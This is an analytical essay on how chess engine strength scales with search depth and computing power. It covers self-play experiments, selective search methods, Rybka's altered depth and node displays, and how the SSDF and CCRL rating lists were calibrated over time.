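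He had the engine Houdini 1.5a play itself at every depth from 6 to 20 plies, for 24,000 games in all. Each game involved two of the fifteen versions, so each version played 3,200 games on average. The curve he fitted to the ratings has a slope of about 142 points per ply at depth 6 and about 66 at depth 20, so an extra ply still helped at depth 20 but added a little less than half as many points as at depth 6.

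Daniel Shawul got a similar result with his engine Scorpio and posted it in *Diminishing return*, a forum thread started by the programmer Ed Schröder.

| Engine | Depths | Games | An early ply | The deepest ply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz 6 | 5 to 12 | 21,000 | 159 points (6th) | 84 points (12th) |
| Quazar 0.4 | 1 to 10 | 22,500 | 214 points (6th) | 147 points (10th) |
| Scorpio | 6 to 15 | about 59,000 | 154 points (7th) | 71 points (15th) |
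| Houdini 1.5a | 6 to 20 | 24,000 | 142 points (6th) | 66 points (20th) |

All four engines show the decline, but the value of a ply varies by engine. The tenth ply added 147 points to Quazar and about 115 to Fritz and Scorpio.

Self-play gives only the differences between ratings. To put Houdini on the human scale, Ferreira set the rating of the depth-20 version from the 2013 Candidates Tournament, which decided the challenger for the world championship. The ratings of the other fourteen versions follow by subtraction.

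A single tournament is a weak anchor for these ratings. No engine played in it, so the link between engine and human ratings relies on an assessment of the players' moves rather than on results against them. The tournament's 56 games were all among eight of the best players in the world, so the ratings are unchecked for most of the human range. Any error in the anchor moves all fifteen ratings by the same amount.

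An anchor at one depth also cannot be used to check the size of the rating gaps between depths. If the value of a ply fell evenly from 142 points to 66, Houdini gained about 1,450 points between depths 6 and 20. If self-play stretches differences by a quarter, the true gap would be 1,160 points, and the human rating assigned to depth 6 would be about 290 points too low, even if the anchor at depth 20 were exact. A second anchor, for instance from games between club players, would have exposed such an error.

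### Counting changes of mind

Matches at great depth are slow. Games between 14-ply and 15-ply copies of Schröder's engine ProDeo averaged 87 minutes, and he stopped after about a hundred. Many researchers therefore used a faster measure. They searched a set of positions to increasing depths and counted how often the last ply changed the engine's choice of move, since an extra ply can improve play only if it sometimes changes that choice.

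Newborn had proposed in 1985 that this count predicts the rating gain:

gain from ply d+1 = gain from ply d × (change rate at d+1 / change rate at d)

If the engine changes its move in 20% of positions at one ply and 18% at the next, the gain should fall by a tenth.

In 1997 Robert Hyatt and Newborn searched 347 positions to 14 plies with Hyatt's program Crafty. The change rate stayed at about 15% to 17% from the ninth ply to the fourteenth. Heinz repeated the test in 1998 with his own program, DarkThought, and again found new best moves in about 16% of searches at 11 to 14 plies. By Newborn's formula, the fourteenth ply should have been worth nearly as much as the ninth. The later matches with Fritz contradict this, since the gain from one more ply fell from 134 points at the ninth ply to 84 at the twelfth.

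Part of the trouble was again the sample, because with 347 positions, one standard error on a rate of 16% is about two percentage points, so a slow decline would be hard to see. Guid and Bratko (2007), in *Factors Affecting Diminishing Returns for Searching Deeper*, used Crafty to search more than 40,000 positions from world championship games to 12 plies. In positions that Crafty scored as level or up to a pawn better for one side, its change rate fell from 36% at the third ply to 23% at the twelfth. Where that side was at least two pawns ahead, the rate fell from 37% to 18%. The decline is clear in samples this large, but the rates also depend on the choice of positions, and a test set with more lopsided positions gives lower ones.

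Guid and Bratko also describe a 2005 experiment in which Steenhuisen ran Crafty to 20 plies on older test sets and to 18 plies on 4,500 opening positions. He found that the chance of a new best move falls exponentially with depth, and falls faster near the end of the game. His rates, too, depended on the test set. Guid and Bratko confirmed that the chance falls faster in late positions even when the score is level, though this was clear only after move 50.

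Schröder (2002), in *The law of diminishing returns*, found a much steeper fall with his program Rebel. Its change rate dropped from 39% at the second ply to 3% at the sixteenth and below 2% after that, and he wondered whether faster computers would soon bring very little improvement. Of the 113,768 searches he counted, however, only 2,471 reached 16 plies. Rebel was playing games against the clock, so the searches that went that deep were probably in simple positions, with few pieces or few sensible moves, where the choice seldom changes anyway. In his later match with ProDeo, the fifteenth ply still added 93 points, although with only a hundred games the uncertainty range is about 30 to 170.

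Heinz had a more basic objection to the measure. A program could switch back and forth between two equally good moves at every ply without playing any better. He proposed counting only moves that the program had never preferred at a lower depth. Such moves made up 30% to 50% of the changes in the 14-ply searches of Crafty and DarkThought, and about a third of the changes at the twelfth ply in Guid and Bratko's evenly balanced positions.

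We can also check Newborn's formula against the match results. Crafty's change rate in level positions fell from 32% at the sixth ply to 23% at the twelfth. If Fritz's gain of 159 points at the sixth ply shrank by the same ratio, it would be 114 at the twelfth, but Fritz gained only 84. Adam Hair, replying to Ajedrecista, published figures for Houdini 2.0c on 2,000 quiet positions, where the change rate fell from 20% at the sixth ply to 8% at the twentieth. Starting from Ferreira's 142 points, this predicts about 55, but he found 66. The engines and positions do not match exactly, so neither comparison is strict. Still, the formula's prediction is too high in one case and too low in the other, so it seems safer to use it for the direction of the trend than for the number of points.

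### A slow curve or a ceiling

The phrase "diminishing returns" has two meanings, which the forum discussion of Scorpio's results brought out. Ajedrecista saw that the gain per ply falls in proportion to depth, so that strength follows a logarithm. Shawul obtained an excellent fit with the formula

rating = 1,037 × ln(depth) − 2,397

but concluded that returns were *not* diminishing much, because a logarithm never levels off and would eventually pass 20,000 points. Ajedrecista replied that this would take more than 200 million plies, whereas the longest possible game of chess, by one estimate, lasts about 11,900.

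Both men were describing the same curve, but one was looking at how much strength each extra ply adds and the other at whether those gains ever end. Strength must have a ceiling, since an engine that sees to the end of every line cannot improve, but results over ten plies can hardly reveal it.

Two different curves fit Scorpio's figures about equally well. Shawul's logarithm reproduces all nine gains to within 7 points, and a curve in which every ply is worth 9% less than the one before reproduces them to within about 8. Under the second curve, Scorpio could never rise more than 700 points above its 15-ply version, however deep it searched. The ratings of the deepest versions have margins of error of 7 to 9 points, so these data can't show which curve is right.

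| Depth | Points above 15 plies, logarithm | Points above 15 plies, curve with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 298 | 268 |
| 30 | 719 | 535 |
| 60 | 1,438 | 689 |

At 20 plies the two forecasts differ by only 30 points, which a long match could detect. At 60 plies one forecast is twice the other. Even more curves fit noisier data. In another thread, *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth*, programmers discussed results up to 14 plies in which each gain was uncertain by about 55 points. They fitted these results with a logarithm, a power formula and a seven-parameter ratio of polynomials. H. G. Muller, a chess engine programmer, thought a straight line was good enough after the first four plies. He expected the early plies to be worth more because the engine had not yet begun to shorten its weaker lines.

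Ferreira's results do not settle the shape of the curve either. A logarithmic curve that gains 142 points from one more ply at depth 6 gains about 40 at depth 20, well below the 66 Ferreira measured, so Houdini's returns shrank more slowly than a logarithm predicts.

### The evaluation function and the value of a ply

Better chess knowledge could make an extra ply worth either less or more. If the evaluation function already ranks the right move first, searching deeper only confirms it, so the extra ply is worth less. Hyatt argued almost the reverse in the same forum thread. He wrote that a program that only counts material gains little from an extra ply until it can search to the end of the game, whereas a program with good positional judgement can use the extra tactical depth to play better.

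The evidence leans towards the first view, but it is thin. Sadikov and Bratko (2006), in *Search Versus Knowledge Revisited Again*, studied endgames with few pieces, which a computer can search to any depth. They found that the amount of knowledge in the program affects when diminishing returns set in. Guid and Bratko report that diminishing returns set in earlier with the better evaluation function. Lotech's larger gain per ply in 1990 also supports the first view. Lotech was Hitech with some of the knowledge removed, which makes the comparison useful, but its matches had only 16 games each.

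Guid and Bratko's comparison of Crafty with Rybka seems to offer much more data. Rybka, rated over 250 points higher than Crafty, changed its move less often at every depth. In the level positions, it did so 29% of the time at the third ply and 19% at the twelfth, compared with 36% and 23% for Crafty. They attributed the difference to Rybka's better evaluation function.

Another explanation is that Rybka counts depth differently, reporting three or four plies fewer than other engines. Most of the gap disappears if we compare each Rybka depth with a Crafty depth four plies greater: 27.0% against 27.8% at Rybka's fifth ply, and 22.9% against 23.2% at its eighth. Rybka may have changed its chosen move less often mainly because it was searching deeper than its reported depth.

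### Copies as opponents

We should expect self-play to overstate the gain from an extra ply, because two copies of one engine misevaluate the same positions. If the engine undervalues a certain kind of attack, neither copy will play for it, so the deeper copy rarely loses a game because of the flaw. The deeper copy also searches nearly everything its opponent does, plus one ply. An unrelated opponent will sometimes reach positions that the engine misevaluates at any depth it can manage, and the extra ply helps little there.

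*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* notes that Stockfish's developers test new versions against old ones, which inflates the measured progress. Those versions differ in code as well as depth, so we can't assume the same amount of inflation in experiments that vary only depth. Heinz acknowledged that the size of rating differences in self-play was an unresolved question, but still considered self-play the best method available.

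Deep Blue's gain on Kasparov, about 115 points per ply with a range from 50 to just under 200, is a rough outside check on self-play results. In self-play, the tenth, eleventh and twelfth plies added an average of 97 points each to Fritz. The comparison gives no sign that self-play exaggerates the gain, but the range is wide enough to hide a considerable exaggeration, Deep Blue also benefited from a better evaluation function, and a ply was not the same thing in the two machines. The results are stronger evidence against the 1990 forecast of 200 points per ply, which was based on shallower searches. At Deep Blue's depths, Fritz gained less than that even in self-play.

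A better test would play both depths against the same group of unrelated engines. None of the four large experiments did this. If self-play exaggerates every rating gap by the same proportion, the return from an extra ply still halves, and only the point values are wrong. A bias that changed with depth would also distort the shape of the decline.

### Answers to the first two questions

Within one engine, a greater search depth means a stronger system. In the large experiments, the deeper copy outscored the shallower one at every step from the second ply to the twentieth. The two copies shared blind spots, but these are unlikely to have reversed such a regular result. The matches don't show that the deeper of two different engines is stronger, because each engine had its own evaluation function and its own way of counting plies.

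An extra ply added less strength at greater depths. Its value fell by about half between the sixth and twelfth ply in Fritz, the seventh and fifteenth in Scorpio, and the sixth and twentieth in Houdini.

For some engines, strength grew more evenly per doubling of depth than per ply. Scorpio gained 718 points when its depth doubled from 6 to 12 plies, and 718 again from 7 to 14. Fritz gained 714 from 5 to 10 and 731 from 6 to 12, though each engine's two ranges overlap. But Quazar gained 590 points from 2 to 4 plies and 932 from 5 to 10, so the gain from a doubling isn't constant either. Anyone converting depth into strength had to measure the rate for the particular engine and range of depths.

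## 1990 to 2017: how selective search changed what a ply counted

Belle searched every legal move down to its stated depth. This began to change around 1990, when programmers found safer ways to search selectively than those used by the programs Belle had beaten. Houdini, some thirty years after Belle, also reported its depth in plies, but it searched most moves only shallowly, so each ply of reported depth took far less work.

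The older selective programs used chess-specific rules to pick out plausible moves, while the newer methods use a shallow search to find where a deep one is unnecessary. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2008) reports that programs with such methods had won every world computer championship since 1992, and describes Deep Blue as "probably the last brute-force searcher".

### Null-move pruning

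In chess, moving is nearly always better than passing, and null-move pruning relies on this. Suppose White is to move with ten plies left to search, and Black could have held White to +1 by choosing differently earlier in the line. Black will then avoid this position if White can get +1 or more from it. To check this with less computation, the engine lets White pass and searches Black's replies to only seven plies. If White still scores at least +1, a real move would presumably score at least as much, so the engine drops the position without trying any of White's moves.

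After a real move, the engine would have searched Black's replies to nine plies. At a branching factor of 6, searching two fewer plies cuts the work to 1/36, and the engine does this throughout the tree. Programmers call the reduction in depth R, so here R is 2.

The engine may not pass when it is in check, or twice in a row. Programmers also switch the method off in endgames with only kings and pawns, where a player is often in zugzwang (every move makes the position worse). Passing would then be the best choice, so the method's reasoning fails. In other positions, the danger is the horizon effect, since a seven-ply search misses a threat that takes nine plies to carry out.

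David-Tabibi and Netanyahu measured both the saving and the danger with their engine Genesis on 138 tactical positions.

| | Nodes at depth 9 | Nodes at depth 10 | Growth | Solved at depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | 1.65 billion | 11.04 billion | 6.7 times | 71 |
| R = 2 | 0.60 billion | 1.89 billion | 3.1 times | 66 |
| R = 3 | 0.27 billion | 0.86 billion | 3.2 times | 65 |

The search tree grows erratically from one ply to the next. On a larger set of 869 positions, the R = 2 tree grew by a factor of 3.2 from depth 9 to depth 10, but by 6.2 from depth 10 to depth 11. Averaged over both steps, the branching factor was 4.4 for R = 2 and 3.1 for R = 3, so the more aggressive R = 3 setting roughly halved the old factor of 6.

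They also ran eight-ply searches on 434 positions with a forced mate in four moves, which takes seven plies. The engine found 433 of the mates with R = 1, 385 with R = 2, and 379 with R = 3. The three versions differed only in R and all searched to a nominal depth of eight, so nominal depth did not have a fixed meaning even within one engine.

Genesis still did better overall with R = 3. It solved fewer positions at a given depth than with R = 1, but it searched so many fewer nodes that it could go deeper. At depth 10, the R = 3 version solved 65 of the tactical positions, using about half the nodes that the R = 1 version needed to solve 64 at depth 9.

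The method in the paper's title recovers most of what the engine misses. When the result of the pass would let the engine drop a position, the engine first searches White's real moves one ply less deeply than planned. If none of them reaches the required score, the position is a zugzwang, and the engine searches it again at full depth. This version found 431 of the 434 mates. With equal thinking time, it scored 68½ out of 100 against the ordinary R = 2 version, a lead of about 135 rating points, with a range of 100 to 175 at one standard error either way. At 77 points per doubling of speed, the rate implied by the 1990 forecast, a few lines of code added about as much strength as nearly two doublings.

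### Late move reductions and extensions

Late move reductions use the ranking of moves that an engine has after each round of search. In the next round, the engine searches the first few moves to full depth and the rest to perhaps three or four plies less. If a reduced move beats the best score so far, most engines search it again at full depth.

Regan explains that this saves so much computation because, with alpha-beta pruning, the branching factor is close to the square root of the number of moves. If fewer than four moves per position get the full depth, and the rest take little computation, the branching factor falls below 2. However, the engine takes longer to find good moves that it ranks low. In an extreme case, where it searches low-ranked moves to half the nominal depth, it can miss a mate in five plies until the tenth round.

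Extensions make an engine search some moves more deeply than others. A singular extension, for example, does this when a position's value depends on one move, because an error about that move would pass straight up the tree. Many engines therefore display two numbers, such as 15/50. The first is the nominal depth, which is the round of search, and the second is the length of the longest line in that round.

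### The same work at two branching factors

If an engine with branching factor b examines b^D nodes to reach depth D, then a budget of N nodes takes it to

D = log(N) / log(b).

Real engines do not keep to one branching factor, but the formula shows how large the effect is.

| Branching factor | Depth from 1 billion nodes | Extra depth per doubling | Nodes needed for depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11.6 plies | 0.4 | 3.7 million billion |
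| 3 | 18.9 plies | 0.6 | 3.5 billion |
| 2 | 29.9 plies | 1.0 | 1 million |

At a million nodes a second, a search to depth 20 takes one second with a branching factor of 2 and 116 years with a factor of 6. Two engines with these branching factors that both report 20 plies have therefore done very different searches. We also can't convert their difference in depth into strength at the old rate of 200 points per ply. With a billion nodes each, the more selective engine searches 18 plies deeper, so the old rate would make it more than 3,600 points stronger, which is implausible.

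A forum thread, *Is rybka ply depth display reliable?*, includes the output of four engines that all chose the same rook move in one position.

| Engine | Reported depth | Reported nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Shredder 11 | 15 | 710 million |
| Arasan 10.4 | 17 | 1.9 billion |
| Glaurung 2.0.1 | 20 | 4.8 billion |
| Rybka 2.3.2a | 22 | 414 million |

Search depth is also a poor way to rank engines. In *Is Stockfish secret simply search depth?*, Jouni noted that Stockfish reached 50 plies in ten minutes on an old processor, while most other engines reached 30 to 40, and wondered whether that explained its lead. Ajedrecista replied that EXchess had reached great depths without being a top engine, and that Rybka had been among the strongest engines while reporting low depths.

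### Rybka's displayed figures

Chess programmers often say that Rybka's authors altered the numbers it displayed. The claim is true of both depth and node counts.

metax, in *Question to Larry Kaufman about Rybka*, put the matter to Larry Kaufman, who had worked on the engine's evaluation function. Kaufman confirmed that Rybka subtracted three plies from its depth. The practice was older than his involvement and he did not know the original reason, but he thought it defensible, because Rybka pruned its last three plies much more heavily than earlier programs had. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote the rival engine Sjeng, objected that nobody outside the other companies could know how heavily their programs pruned. The three plies account for most of the four-ply shift that brings Rybka's changes of mind into line with Crafty's in Guid and Bratko's data.

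Kaufman did not defend the node count. *Node counting*, by BB+, collects posts by Rybka's main author, Vasik Rajlich, that show how the count changed. In March 2004 an early version reported 1.2 million nodes a second, which was normal for the time. In February 2006 Rajlich explained that the displayed number now combined two quantities, one of them a ticker used only to time checks for input. According to BB+, later versions counted only White's moves and divided by seven, which made the total about fourteen times too low. A participant in *Rybka is made out of People! (serious problem exposed)* reported that Rajlich had agreed to look again at how Rybka 3 would count nodes.

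If the same factor applies to version 2.3.2a, Rybka had searched 25 plies and about 5.8 billion nodes in the position above, more than any of the other three. Its display made it look like a program that knew a great deal about chess and searched little. The motive is less certain. metax suspected marketing, and Hyatt recalled that people once took a low node count as a sign of intelligence, which made it good advertising. Joona Kiiski, one of Stockfish's programmers, thought the reason might just be laziness.

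### Points per doubling

Doubling one engine's nodes or thinking time avoids most of these problems. If an engine undercounts its nodes by a factor of fourteen both before and after the doubling, the ratio is still two. Testers therefore began to measure the gain in strength per doubling instead of per ply.

In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos had Houdini 3 play copies of itself that searched half as many nodes per move. He ran 5,000 games for each of the first six doublings and about 1,000 for each of the last three. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) tested Stockfish 8, a 2016 version that predates the engine's neural evaluation. He started at 17.5 million nodes per move, where a public rating list gave the engine 3,302 points, and halved the thinking time twelve times.

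| Nodes per move after doubling (approx.) | Houdini 3 | Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 303 | – |
| 8,000 | 280 | 335 |
| 16,000 | 237 | 201 |
| 32,000 | 208 | 277 |
| 64,000 | 179 | 86 |
| 128,000 | 156 | 175 |
| 256,000 | 136 | 53 |
| 512,000 | 134 | 67 |
| 1 million | 115 | 108 |
| 2 million | 93 | 35 |
| 4 million | 79 | 28 |
| 8 million | 78 | 20 |
| 17 million | – | 14 |

Laskos's original series ended at 79 points, and he added the last doubling later. At a branching factor near 2, a doubling adds about one ply, so it makes sense that his final figures are close to the 66 points per ply that Ferreira measured at depth 20 with an older Houdini.

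Hippke's series is much noisier. He played only 100 games at each of the top steps, and even if 70 of those were draws, the standard error of each gain is nearly 20 points. The top four gains are too uncertain to compare with each other, but their average of 24 points is clearly lower than any of Houdini's gains.

The usual figure in chess forums is 70 points per doubling. The return starts near 300 points and falls below 20, passing 70 at a different node count for each engine. Stockfish 8 averaged 76 points per doubling between about 140,000 and one million nodes, while Houdini 3 was still just above 70 at eight million. Laskos extrapolated from his fitted curve to get returns of 70 points in games of 40 moves in four minutes, 55 in games ten times as long, and 45 when each side has two hours for 40 moves, but he did not play these games.

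As in the matches at fixed depth, the return falls partly because draws become more common. In Houdini's matches, the share of draws rose from 16% at the first doubling to 64% at the twelfth. Wins per loss also fell, from 11 to about 5 over the first six doublings. They then stayed mostly between 4 and 5, so draws explain most of the later decline in the return.

Adam Hair found an even clearer case with the engine Gaviota in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*. Its gain per doubling fell from 194 Elo points at 2,000 nodes to 124 at 128,000. When he left out draws, it fell only from 265 to 245. Muller suggested starting games from positions on the brink of being won or lost, so that a small advantage in play would affect the result. The gain per doubling might fall much less in such games, which would mean that the measured gain depends partly on the test and not only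 on the engine.

Hippke at first said that the 70-point range corresponded to minutes of thinking on current computers. His own ladder contradicts this, since the kind of four-core machine he meant searched about 7.8 million nodes a second and passed that range in a fraction of a second. When a reader asked about the mismatch, he conceded that the figure was "forum wisdom".

### Dividing progress between hardware and software

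*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) found that chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, and that better hardware might account for about half of the gain. Grace called the estimates very noisy. Progress was smooth until about 2008, when the Swedish rating list shows a jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* estimates that the jump equals four years of progress at the earlier rate.

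Running a new engine on an old computer isolates the software's contribution more directly. In 2020 Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8, which played at about 3,400 on a modern machine, would still reach about 3,000 on a 300 MHz Pentium II from 1997. He also estimated that it would have matched Kasparov on a 1994 home computer. In the 2021 version he moved that date to 1997, still about nine years before the engines of the time reached Kasparov's level on PCs.

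These dates depend heavily on thinking time. Hippke lists a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 at 6,200 nodes a second. At three minutes per move, it could search 1.1 million nodes, which his ladder rates at about 3,200 points, well above Kasparov's rating. The true figure could be lower, because old machines had little memory and Hippke allows an error of "a factor of a few" in matching speeds to years. The rating also comes from an engine list, not the human scale. But even if that list is 300 points too high, Stockfish 8 would need to search only about a million positions per move to narrowly beat Kasparov, less than a ten-thousandth of the nearly 40 billion that Deep Blue needed.

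Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, saw that a comparison like this answers only one of two questions. He distinguished better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. To separate them he proposed two experiments:

- Run the old engine on the hardware of its day, and find how little computation the new engine needs to beat it.
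- Run the new engine on new hardware, and find how much computation the old engine needs to catch up.

The first measures how much better the software became at the level of play its predecessors aimed for. The second also counts the adaptation to faster machines, and should give a larger number. Hippke's ladder shows how much larger, since Stockfish 8 makes up 300 points with one doubling of computation near the bottom but needs six to seven doublings, or about a hundred times the computation, near the top. On Hippke's measurements, Stockfish 8 could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, and no practical amount of computation would have raised the 1995 winner to the level of 2015.

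Hippke tried the second experiment over a shorter period in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times the computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good home processors became about eight times faster in those years. Software therefore contributed five doublings and hardware about three.

The post itself puts hardware's share of the improvement at 30% to 50%, which seems to rest on a mistake. An eightfold speedup raised Stockfish 3 by 189 points, and Hippke divided this by the gap between the two versions, which was 379 points on a public list and 631 in the developers' own tests. But those gaps compare the versions on roughly equal hardware, so they measure only the gain from software, and the gain from hardware has to be added to get the total. Hardware then accounts for 189 of 568 points, or a third, using the public list, and less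 than a quarter using the developers' tests. Hippke later rejected any fixed percentage, because each further doubling of hardware adds less, so software's share grows with the length of the period.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) appears to find the opposite. Across 31 data points on the ratings and speeds of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, or 73 per doubling. Computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings. Ratings rose roughly linearly, by about 38 points a year, while computing power grew exponentially, by 38% a year.

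Software improved over the same decades as computers did, so a regression on computing power alone attributes nearly all of the combined gain to hardware. The 88% is therefore not hardware's share of the progress. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this when they include "the algorithm changes needed to harness it" in the contribution of computing power. They also measured computing power in positions per second, which not all engines count the same way. Programs were typically about 180 points above or below the fitted line, the difference that a fivefold change in computing power would produce.

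A steady 73 points per doubling over six decades is compatible with the falling returns in Houdini and Stockfish. Each engine's curve flattens with more computation, but programmers kept writing new engines that made better use of faster machines, and the straight line joins points from many engines' curves. The line predicted the next generation's strength fairly well as long as programmers kept finding improvements. Without a new engine, faster computers would have added only 14 to 35 points per doubling to Stockfish 8 beyond a million nodes per move.

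## 1984 to 2026: whether the rating scale itself held still

The straight line through six decades of ratings means little unless a rating point stayed the same size throughout. Self-play matches avoid this problem because the two copies play each other directly, but engines from different decades rarely do. Their ratings come from lists compiled by volunteers, who have changed the hardware and shifted the whole scale several times.

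### The Swedish list

The rating list that most long-run studies use began in 1984, when Göran Grottling, a newspaper journalist, spent his evenings calculating ratings from match results with pencil, paper and a pocket calculator. He described this to Mally (1990) in *Interview mit dem Interviewer Göran Grottling über die Schwedische Rating-Liste*. Members of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) supplied the results. They play the games at home, normally in matches of 20 games with two hours for 40 moves. *The SSDF Rating List 2020-07-11* (2020) draws on 153,481 games by 391 computers.

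Each rating belongs to a program on a particular computer, so one program can appear twice on the list. Programs use their own opening books (stored opening moves), so a programmer can prepare traps for well-known rivals. The testers counter this by varying the opponents and including old programs that the programmer probably never prepared for. They avoid pairing programs more than 400 points apart because such one-sided matches provide little information. Games stay in the calculation after a computer drops off the published list, which helps keep the scale stable.

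Every rating has a 95% margin of error. In 1989 the chess computer Mephisto Polgar entered the list at 2,057, give or take 57 points, after 94 games. After 1,693 games its rating was 1,973, so the first figure was 84 points too high.

That sort of error is more common at the top of the list, because a program is more likely to lead if it has been lucky. In early 1994 the association looked at 28 recent programs and found that half had lost rating points as they played more games. Most of those that lost points had started with high ratings. The association attributed this to chance, but selection would produce the same pattern. A graph of each year's leading program therefore slightly overstates its rating, especially when the leader is new.

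### CCRL

The volunteers who run the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) have tested engines since 2005 under different conditions. The table compares the Swedish rules with CCRL's conditions for its main list.

| | SSDF | CCRL |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 40 moves in 2 hours | equivalent of 40 moves in 15 minutes on an Intel i7-4770k |
| Hardware | a few standard computers, replaced from time to time | any computer, with the time limit adjusted for its speed |
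| Openings | the program's own book | general books, at most 12 moves per side, shared by all engines in an event |
| Thinking on the opponent's time | yes | no |
| Usual match | 20 games | 30 games |

Under CCRL's earlier rules, a tester timed a standard calculation by the engine Crafty and divided the seconds by 1.2 to get the minutes allowed for 40 moves. A computer that took 55 seconds therefore had 46 minutes instead of the standard 40. Adjusting the time this way keeps the amount of computation roughly equal across computers, so progress on CCRL's list comes mostly from software, while progress on the Swedish list also comes from faster computers. *Stockfish 15 64-bit 1CPU and 4CPU Gauntlets for CCRL 40/15* (Banks, 2022) reports that CCRL had 1.39 million games by 3,092 programs by May 2022.

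### The tie to human ratings

Grottling regarded games between computers as a substitute for games against people, which he could not arrange in sufficient numbers. He told Mally that he would disown the list if he came to believe that computer games had no bearing on play against humans. The association played several hundred tournament games between computers and people, and raised or lowered the whole list to match the results.

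Early recalibrations nearly always lowered the ratings on the SSDF list. Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* records two cuts around 1985, of 49 and 23 points, then smaller ones in each of the next three years and one of about 70 points in 1989, for a total of about 180 points. Another cut of 100 points followed in 2000 because the top programs' ratings were too high compared with those of humans.

Grottling gave two possible reasons for the early cuts. The list might have started too high, or people might have become better at playing against computers. In the second case, an unchanged machine's rating on the human scale would have fallen as its opponents learned.

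These cuts left the gaps between programs unchanged, but they affect graphs that combine ratings from different years. If a graph uses ratings as first published, the cuts between 1985 and 2000 hide nearly 300 points of progress, or more than five years' worth at the 50 points a year that Grace measured.

By 2003 the level was again in doubt. ChessBase's *The first chess program to break 2800!* (2003) reported that Shredder had just become the first program to pass 2,800 on the Swedish list. A month later, Sonas's *Computers vs computers and humans* (2003) put Shredder at 2,700 to 2,720, using a method that gave games against humans twice the weight of games against computers.

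Even in games against humans, a program's rating depended on which humans it played. Shredder scored 8½ out of 10 in each of two tournaments in Argentina, but one field was 120 points weaker than the other, so the scores implied strengths of about 2,740 and 2,620. Sonas also had evidence that the best programs scored worse than Elo's formula predicts against much weaker humans, and better than it predicts against players rated above 2,600.

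Errors in the rating scale affect the date when computers overtook people at chess. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates it to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 on the Swedish list and the best human rating was Kasparov's 2,851. If the list was still 100 points too high, as the figures for Shredder suggest, the date moves to 2008.

By July 2020 the top program had 3,558 points, 676 more than the highest rating any human has reached. A human with that record rating would score 2% against the program, equivalent to four draws in 100 games. If the list understated the program's rating by 100 points, the human would score 1.1%. Distinguishing the two cases would take about 500 games, and a leading player is unlikely to agree to play that many.

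Without human opponents who could compete with engines, the level of each rating list became a convention. *Progress over the last 18 years*, a discussion begun by Banks, puts Stockfish 17 near 3,640 on CCRL's main list in December 2024. Yet *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports a rating of 3,745 for Stockfish 14, three versions older, on CCRL's list for faster games. Chessprogramming wiki's *Playing Strength* warns that relative strength does not carry over strictly from one time limit to another either.

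### Whether computer games stretch the scale

Changing every rating by the same amount cannot correct gaps between ratings that are the wrong size. Tomic (2000) argued in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate* that the Swedish ratings were too high for the top programs and too low for the bottom ones. He wrote that programs of the time had similar strengths and weaknesses, so the one that was better at short-range tactics beat the others more heavily than it would beat a varied group of humans. He suggested replacing the 400 in Elo's formula with a number between 200 and 300 for games between computers.

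Estimates of the stretch varied widely. Grottling reported that the magazine editor Enrique Irazoqui thought games between computers doubled the true rating gaps, while his successor, Larry Kaufman, put the factor at 1.25. Grottling suspected that even 1.25 was too high. A participant in *Vintage .... Rating List Winboard from June 1999 (16:42)* noted that one proposed conversion implied that the engine list compressed the gaps instead, with 300 points on it equal to 500 on the human scale.

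As with self-play, stretching the rating scale by a constant factor would change the size of the gains but not the shape of the trend. The shape would be wrong only if the factor changed over time, and there are too few games against humans after about 2005 to check whether it did.

### The trend from 1984 to 2018

AI Impacts took the rating of the best program on the Swedish list at the end of each year and looked for discontinuities, or jumps ahead of the trend. It treated the trend as linear and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. It found no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The largest, in 2008, was four years, and it stands out because the rest of the trend is so regular.

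AI Impacts took its figures from Wikipedia's table of the Swedish ratings, which it did not verify. Our World in Data's widely used chart *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) states that its values for 1985 to 2019 come from the same Swedish list, copied by hand from a video. The smooth rise in both graphs therefore reflects a single set of measurements.

### The jump in 2008

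The best engine on the Swedish list before the jump was Rybka 2.3.1, running on a 1.2 GHz Athlon with a single processor. After critics complained about its outdated computers, the association bought machines with a four-core Intel Q6600, twice the clock speed, eight times the memory and a 64-bit operating system. Rybka 3 entered the list on the new hardware, so the leading rating rose because both the engine and the computer had changed.

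The testers later ran Rybka 3 on the old Athlon as well, so the two can be separated. The ratings are from ChessBase's *Rybka Fritz lead on the computer rating lists*.

| Engine and computer | Rating | 95% range | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rybka 2.3.1 on the Athlon | 2,925 | 2,901 to 2,949 | 842 |
| Deep Rybka 3 on the Athlon | 3,066 | 3,016 to 3,117 | 190 |
| Deep Rybka 3 on the Q6600 | 3,227 | 3,196 to 3,263 | 673 |

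The new version added 141 points and the new computer 161, for a total of 302. Both gains depend on the middle rating, which is based on only 190 games, so the software's share of the total could be anywhere from about 30% to 65%.

Other evidence supports a split of this kind. Deep Shredder 11 gained 130 points from the new computer, and Grace reports an average gain of about 120 for all programs. She attributes most of that to the extra cores and the 64-bit system, and at most 30 points to the doubled clock speed. The software gain can be estimated from lists that did not change hardware in 2008. Dan Cooper recalculated CCRL's ratings year by year in clumma's thread *CCRL draw percentage?*, and his figures put Rybka 3 ahead of version 2.3.2a by 107 points. On another list, CEGT, the gap was about 80 points (Schüle 2008, *CEGT*).

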